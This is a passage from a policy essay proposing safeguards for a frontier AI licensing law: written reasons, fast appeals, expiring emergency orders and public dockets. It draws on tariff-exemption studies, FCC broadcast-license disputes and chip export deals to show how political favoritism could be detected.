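Anthropic also had unusually good evidence, because the president and Hegseth had published angry statements. A more careful official would cite a cyber risk and say nothing about Larkspur's founder. Anthropic could also afford two lawsuits at once. The docket lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military leaders, industry groups and employees of its competitors, backing that a small developer could hardly expect. Even so, Anthropic waited 27 days for its first relief, longer than the whole 18-day restriction on Fable 5.

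### Clauses that would make an appeal worth having

A licensing law should require written reasons on the day of a refusal. The reasons should identify the published standard the model failed, the evidence, and what the developer could change to pass. They should also explain why a smaller measure, such as disabling one feature, would not be enough. Section 3252 already requires a similar explanation, but Hegseth met that requirement with a boilerplate sentence, so the licensing law should invalidate any order that does not discuss specific alternatives. The official who signs the technical assessment should not be negotiating with the company about anything else.

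Courts normally judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it made its decision. Congress could write this rule into the statute and let the government add new evidence only if the danger is new. Larkspur would then know which reasons it had to answer, and the government could not replace a bad reason with a better one after the lawsuit began.

A public docket would show when Larkspur applied, each request for more information, each pause in the review clock and the final decision, so an official could not stall the application for three months without leaving a record. It should also list meetings and calls about the application with anyone outside the agency, including the White House. The agency could withhold trade secrets and dangerous technical details, but not dates or officials' names.

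Appeals should go to one court on a fixed schedule. If the agency had 45 days to decide, Larkspur had ten to appeal and the court had 30 to rule, the process would take 85 days, less than S. 5616 allows for the first review alone. Courts can work this quickly. In January 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on the law against TikTok one week after hearing arguments. The statute should apply the APA's standards to every order that keeps Americans from using a model, including orders issued under export-control law. It should also put the burden of proof on the government whenever the government stops a model already on sale.

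Emergency orders should expire automatically. An order might last 14 days, with one extension of up to 60 days if a judge finds a substantial likelihood of serious harm. The agency should not be able to issue a second order on the same evidence. If the danger lasts longer, 74 days is enough time for the agency to use the ordinary procedure.

Expiry dates on licenses need more care, because every renewal gives a hostile official another chance to refuse. Under the APA, many licenses already stay in force while an agency considers a timely renewal application. An AI statute should repeat that protection explicitly, so that Larkspur could not lose its license merely because the agency had not reviewed its application.

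Some evidence will have to stay secret, because a public explanation of how a model breaks into a power station would help the next attacker. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its American wind farms, and the D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. A licensing law should also require an unclassified summary of the classified evidence. The judge should see the full evidence and decide whether the summary is fair. The Pentagon's conduct shows why the judge's review matters, since section 3252 lets it limit disclosure, yet it eventually filed its entire record on Anthropic in public.

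A lawyer with a security clearance could challenge the secret evidence on Larkspur's behalf. But the executive branch grants clearances and can revoke them, and in 2025 President Trump ordered the suspension of clearances at several law firms that had angered him. The court should therefore keep a list of lawyers who already hold clearances and appoint one as soon as an appeal arrives. If the government revokes that lawyer's clearance during the case without a reason the judge accepts, it should lose the right to use the secret evidence.

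## Checking whether decisions favor political friends

A judge hearing Larkspur's appeal will concentrate on that case, but favoritism may show only when someone compares many decisions. Economists have made such comparisons in other fields where companies need government permission.

### Tariff exemptions and campaign donations

The best-documented American example concerns import taxes. In July 2018 the first Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, and by September 2019 they covered almost everything the United States bought from China, about $550 billion a year. A company could ask the Office of the United States Trade Representative, part of the president's executive office, to exempt a product for a year. The office said it would consider whether the tariff would badly harm American interests, whether the product was available outside China, and whether it was strategically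 important to China. The office decided alone, whereas Congress had voted on earlier tariff exemptions.

*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested whether political donations affected decisions on companies' requests for tariff exemptions. Of the 52,747 requests filed, the study analyzed the 7,015 from publicly traded companies with complete records. Officials had approved 14.6% of those.

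American companies may not give money directly to federal candidates, but they can sponsor a political action committee, which collects donations from their managers, employees and shareholders. The researchers added up what each company's committee had given to Republicans and to Democrats in the 2016 election cycle, and divided each total by the company's assets. They used 2016 donations because companies did not know about the tariffs then and so could not have donated to escape them.

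Donors may be larger than other companies or work in different industries, so simply comparing the two groups' approval rates would prove little. The researchers therefore used a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They held constant each company's size, profitability, investment, research spending, lobbying and industry, and the broad type of product. They also included rough measures of the office's three official criteria.

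An increase of one standard deviation (a typical amount by which companies differ) in donations to Republicans raised a company's chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points, while the same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points. For a company with an average chance of approval, the Republican donations would raise it to about 18.5% and the Democratic donations would lower it to about 11.2%. Lobbying added 2.15 points.

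Republican donors might have had an advantage because they had better access to officials and explained their needs better, but that hardly explains the Democratic donors' penalty, since giving money to Democrats does not make an application less informative. Fotak and colleagues also tested whether officials were protecting Republican states hit by Chinese tariffs, industries that usually support Republicans, or companies with many employees. The donation results held up in every test, but the lobbying result weakened in several, so it is less certain.

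The office still mostly followed its official criteria, which mattered far more than donations did. Products on a list of China's strategic industries were 67 percentage points less likely to be approved. The researchers estimate that donations and lobbying together produced about 94 extra approvals, raising the total from roughly 930 to 1,020.

The regression would miss any large differences in how easily importers can replace products of the same broad type. The sample also includes only 13% of the requests and covers one administration. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers wrote that they were only beginning to get data on the few exemptions the Biden administration had handled.

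An exemption also applied to every company that imported the product, so an official who rewarded a friend helped the friend's competitors too. An AI license would go to a single company, so it would be a more precise reward or punishment.

### A cleaner record under the same president

The same administration also ran an exemption program for its 2018 steel and aluminum tariffs, and the researchers found no link between approval and political spending in that program. They examined 14,671 requests, of which officials had approved nearly 89%. The official criteria, such as whether an American manufacturer could supply a substitute, explained the outcomes.

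The Commerce Department handled these requests much more openly. It posted them on a public website and invited comments, and an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct within a department, oversaw the process. American metal producers had a strong interest in catching unjustified exemptions, and they could see requests and object before the department granted an exemption.

This comparison is unusually good evidence that openness helps, because the president and the period were the same. But it isn't a clean experiment, because nearly nine in ten requests succeeded, which gave companies less reason to seek favors. The program also had problems that a study of donations would not detect. In 2019 the department's inspector general warned that officials had held unrecorded conversations with companies opposing requests, which gave an appearance of improper influence. Still,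 the inspector general found and reported this while the program was running.

### Why the same test is weak for frontier AI

Suppose an AI agency has decided ten applications from the administration's allies and ten from its critics, and approved eight of the allies' and five of the critics'. This gap of 30 percentage points is about four times the gap in the tariff example, and it looks like strong evidence of favoritism.

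Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap. It takes the 13 approvals and seven refusals as given and deals them out at random to two groups of ten. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten decisions go to the allies, and in 32,318 of them the allies get at least eight approvals:

32,318 ÷ 184,756 ≈ 0.175

A gap favoring the critics could just as easily have arisen by chance, so an observer should double the result to about 0.35. This means that an agency that ignored politics would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a third of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they rule out chance. If the allies won eight of their ten applications, the critics would have to lose at least eight of theirs for the figure to fall below 0.05.

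The test also misses most real favoritism in such a small sample. Suppose an official approves 80% of allies' applications and only 50% of equally good ones from critics. With ten applications from each side, the test would give a result below 0.05 only about 13% of the time, so a result of 0.35 doesn't show that the agency is fair.

If the same approval rates held over 40 decisions, the figure would fall to about 0.10, and over 60 to about 0.03. But if five frontier developers each applied three times a year, 60 decisions would take four years, a full presidential term. Subtler favoritism would take much longer to detect. An observer would need about 370 applications from each side to have an 80% chance of finding a gap as small as the one in the tariff example.

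Checking for favoritism also requires labeling each applicant as a political friend or opponent of the administration. Donations often don't show which it is. In the tariff study, 76% of the applications from companies with political donations came from companies that gave to both parties. An AI company can also go from ally to enemy of the president within months, so an observer who labels it after seeing the decisions can produce almost any result.

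Approval rates leave out some kinds of misuse. If the official approves all 20 applications but makes the critics wait three months longer, both groups still have a 100 percent approval rate. If Larkspur's founder expects a refusal and never applies, or stops criticizing the president before applying, the threat of refusal has worked, and the approval rates will look fairer as a result.

### What broadcasters' licenses show about single decisions

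With so few decisions, an observer has to look more closely at each one. Broadcasting provides the best examples, because American television stations need FCC licenses and presidents often dislike what the stations air.

After President Nixon's taped remark about The Washington Post's broadcast licenses, challengers contested the licenses of the paper's two Florida stations. License disputes were common at the time. Broadcasting's *Post-Newsweek first victim in 1973 challenge season* (1973) reported that 143 stations nationwide were waiting for their licenses to be settled, so a challenge was not suspicious by itself. But Florida had some 30 television stations, and only the Post's two were challenged, according to Poynter's *A Rememberance of Courage*, a tribute to the paper's owner, Katharine Graham.

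A random choice of two stations from 30 would produce that pair once in 435 tries. This makes pure chance unlikely, but it doesn't prove a political motive, since challengers might have chosen the stations because they were profitable. Nixon's recordings are stronger evidence of a political motive. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* shows that on August 9, 1972, he dictated a memorandum to his adviser John Ehrlichman, and that the topics included Graham, television licenses, the Post and "post-election plans." Investigators will seldom have such recordings, and even these don't prove that Nixon organized the challenges.

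Much of the evidence about the FCC's treatment of ABC in 2026 is public. On April 27, President Trump told the network to fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over comments about him and the first lady. The next day, the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply for new licenses within 30 days, at least two years early, according to Bloomberg Government's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026).

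The FCC's order, *In the Matter of The Walt Disney Company* (2026), has only three short paragraphs. The agency had been investigating Disney, which owns ABC, for possible unlawful discrimination. Its rules allow it to demand an early renewal if it considers one "essential to the proper conduct of an investigation". The FCC states in the order that this one is essential but does not explain why. WABC-TV, ABC's New York station, replied in its *Objection to Unlawful Early Renewal* (2026) that Disney had already produced more than 11,000 pages for investigators, who had never suggested that their usual powers were insufficient.

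Some facts support the FCC. The investigation began in June 2025, long before the comments about the first lady, and the agency called in the licenses of another broadcaster, Bridge News, the day before it acted against ABC. But before these two cases, the FCC had not used this power in 50 years, and WABC-TV argues that Bridge News had committed clear and serious misconduct. In June, FCC chairman Brendan Carr promised to "follow the facts and the law" (Shepardson, 2026, *FCC chair says all options remain on table in ABC license review*).

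Judge Loren AliKhan temporarily blocked the review on November 25, finding that ABC would probably prove retaliation. The judge said the timing was "no coincidence" and that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). The FCC said the ruling was wrong on the facts and the law.

Timing alone would have been weak evidence. According to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026), Trump has threatened broadcasters' licenses for nearly a decade and often complains about ABC. Almost any action against the network would have followed some complaint. Even without a large sample, the timing is more persuasive when combined with a specific demand the day before, a power that had gone unused for decades and an order with no real explanation.

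In 2025 the FCC approved Skydance's $8 billion purchase of Paramount, which owns CBS, on terms that raised a different concern. The deal needed the agency's approval to transfer the broadcast licenses. According to Barr (2025), the review took more than 250 days and ended in a 2–1 vote. The FCC normally aims to finish such reviews within 180 days. StreamTV Insider's *FCC greenlights $8B Paramount-Skydance deal* reports that earlier in the month of the approval, Paramount had settled a lawsuit by Trump for $16 million, to be paid to his future presidential library.

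Days before the approval, Skydance sent Carr written promises about how it would run CBS. The FCC (2025) announced that the new company would offer a range of political viewpoints, have an ombudsman review complaints of bias for at least two years, and establish no diversity programs. Nobody has proved that these promises or the settlement bought the approval. Carr could defend the promises under the FCC's "public interest" standard, which is vague enough to include almost anything. A licensing official who demanded a bias ombudsman from Larkspur would have no such defense if the statute covered only a list of physical and cyber dangers.

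### Chip exports and a share of the revenue

Export licenses for AI chips show how a government can exchange permission for money. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales to China in April 2025, then reversed it a few months later. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within earlier export limits. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for licenses. In December, the administration said it would also allow sales of the much more powerful H200, with a 25% tariff.

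There may be good policy reasons for approving the sales, but the argument David Sacks made for them doesn't explain the payment. Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, argued that the United States gains leverage when Chinese developers rely on American chips, and that a ban encourages China to build its own. A payment to the Treasury does not make a chip safer if it would help the Chinese military, and an exporter should not need to pay for permission to sell a harmless one. Congress has authorized the government to auction other valuable rights, such as the use of radio frequencies, but federal export law forbids it to charge a fee for considering a license application.

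Nvidia and AMD agreed to the same percentage, so the arrangement is not evidence that the government favored one over the other. But the same percentage can hurt some companies more than others. Suppose an AI licensing agency demanded 15% of revenue. If Larkspur had $1 billion in revenue and a 10% profit margin, the $150 million payment would turn its $100 million profit into a $50 million loss. A competitor with the same revenue and a 60% margin would still make $450 million. The arrangement also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it might otherwise consider too dangerous.

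### Five signs of misuse and the records that reveal them

An official could favor a friend at several steps in reviewing an application for an AI license. The agency sets criteria, takes time to consider the application and scores the model. Senior officials then accept or reject the staff's advice and may attach conditions. An honest agency should be able to explain each step by its own rules, so an observer can check one decision against those rules without examining hundreds of others. These steps suggest five signs of favoritism to look for.

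| Sign | Record the law should require | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Secret criteria | Every version of the criteria, with its date and a list of outsiders who saw it | A public test would help attackers or let developers train for it |
| Unequal waiting times | A dated log of every step, showing who had to act next | One application was harder to assess or incomplete |
| Unexplained departures from the rubric | Score sheets for approvals and refusals, with a written reason for every exception | The model posed a danger that the rubric missed |
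| Overruled technical staff | A signed staff recommendation, and the name and reasons of whoever changed the result | Senior officials had intelligence that the staff could not see |
| Conditions unrelated to safety | Every condition, payment and side letter, each matched to a specific danger | The developer offered the promise for its own commercial reasons |

Secret criteria are the hardest sign of favoritism to investigate, as the unpublished 2026 framework for AI models shows. WABC-TV complained that it could not know how to comply with the FCC's rules because the FCC had never stated when diversity programs break them. An AI agency may sometimes have a good reason to keep its criteria secret, but it could still show classified criteria to an auditor with a security clearance. The auditor should check that the agency finalized each version of the criteria before seeing the results and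 used the same version for comparable applicants. A list of who saw drafts would show whether some developers had months to prepare while Larkspur had none.

Comparing only total waiting times can mislead an observer. Suppose Larkspur waits 120 days for a decision and a politically friendly competitor waits 60. If Larkspur took 70 days to answer the agency's questions and the competitor took 10, the agency spent 50 days on each application. But the log should also include the agency's questions, so that an observer can spot needless ones. Observers should also look for unusual speed. An agency may decide a friend's application ahead of earlier ones, or it may pressure a company by moving up a deadline, as the FCC did when it demanded license renewal applications from ABC years early.

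An observer needs the score sheets for both successful and refused applications to compare them. Fotak and colleagues mention Meco, a Tennessee company that makes grills and furniture. It won several tariff exemptions after spending $40,000 on lobbying, even though its parts fell under a Chinese industrial plan, which should have counted against its applications. Politics may explain this, but so could an official's confusion, because no official list of the plan's products existed and many applicants did not know whether their own products were covered. If an AI agency says it made an exception because of a new danger, an observer can check whether it then looked for that danger in other companies' models.

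For overruled staff, even a small number of cases can be informative. Suppose senior officials change the staff's recommendation six times in two years, and every change helps an ally or hurts a critic. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be:

(1/2)^6 = 1/64, or about 1.6%

That is stronger evidence than the 20 approvals and refusals, because it leaves out the easy cases that politics didn't affect. The observer must label the companies before looking at the results. Staff also need to sign their recommendations before senior officials comment. Otherwise, a manager can quietly ask for a different recommendation, leaving nothing to overrule. A division chief signed the ABC order, which shows no commissioner's vote. Such a signature doesn't show who proposed the action, so the record should also list instructions and suggestions from the agency's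 own leaders.

An observer can judge a license condition by checking whether the agency imposed it on other developers whose models posed the same danger. The record should cover promises that the developer made during the review but that are not in the license, like those Anthropic announced when it regained permission to offer Fable 5. It should also include any payment to the president, the president's family or an organization that honors the president.

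Several signs in the same case are more suspicious than one, but how much more depends on whether the signs are related. If an honest agency showed each sign in 20% of its decisions, and the signs were unrelated, at least four of the five would appear together in fewer than 1% of decisions. In practice they are related, and an office with too few experts may be late, explain its scores poorly and depend on senior officials to settle disputes, all without any political motive. If that is the cause, applications from the agency's political allies should show the same problems.

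Outsiders also need to get the records in time to use them. *ACLU Seeks FCC Records Behind Early ABC License Renewals* (Katz, 2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union had to ask the FCC for the records behind its ABC decision, more than three months after the order. The FCC had opened the renewals to public comment, and its notice set filing dates and rules for private contacts about the case (FCC, 2026), but comments on whether to renew a license don't reveal who decided to require early renewal. An AI licensing law should require the agency to publish most records automatically within days of a decision, and to send unredacted copies to an inspector general and the Government Accountability Office. It shouldn't rely on the inspector general alone, since President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

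Congress could also require notice of decisions before they take effect. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved 42–2 in January 2026, would require the Commerce Department to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before licensing certain advanced chips for China or other listed countries. Khawam notes that a similar rule for arms sales has led to about 300 resolutions of disapproval, none of which blocked a sale. According to Khawam, though, the rule makes the decisions public and lets lawmakers object privately beforehand.

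That notice would cover only approvals. It might expose a favor to a friend, but Congress would hear nothing if the department refused a critic's application or never answered it. A notice rule for AI models should therefore also cover refusals, missed deadlines and applications that a developer withdrew. If Larkspur withdraws after a phone call from an official, its withdrawal notice should record who called and what they discussed.
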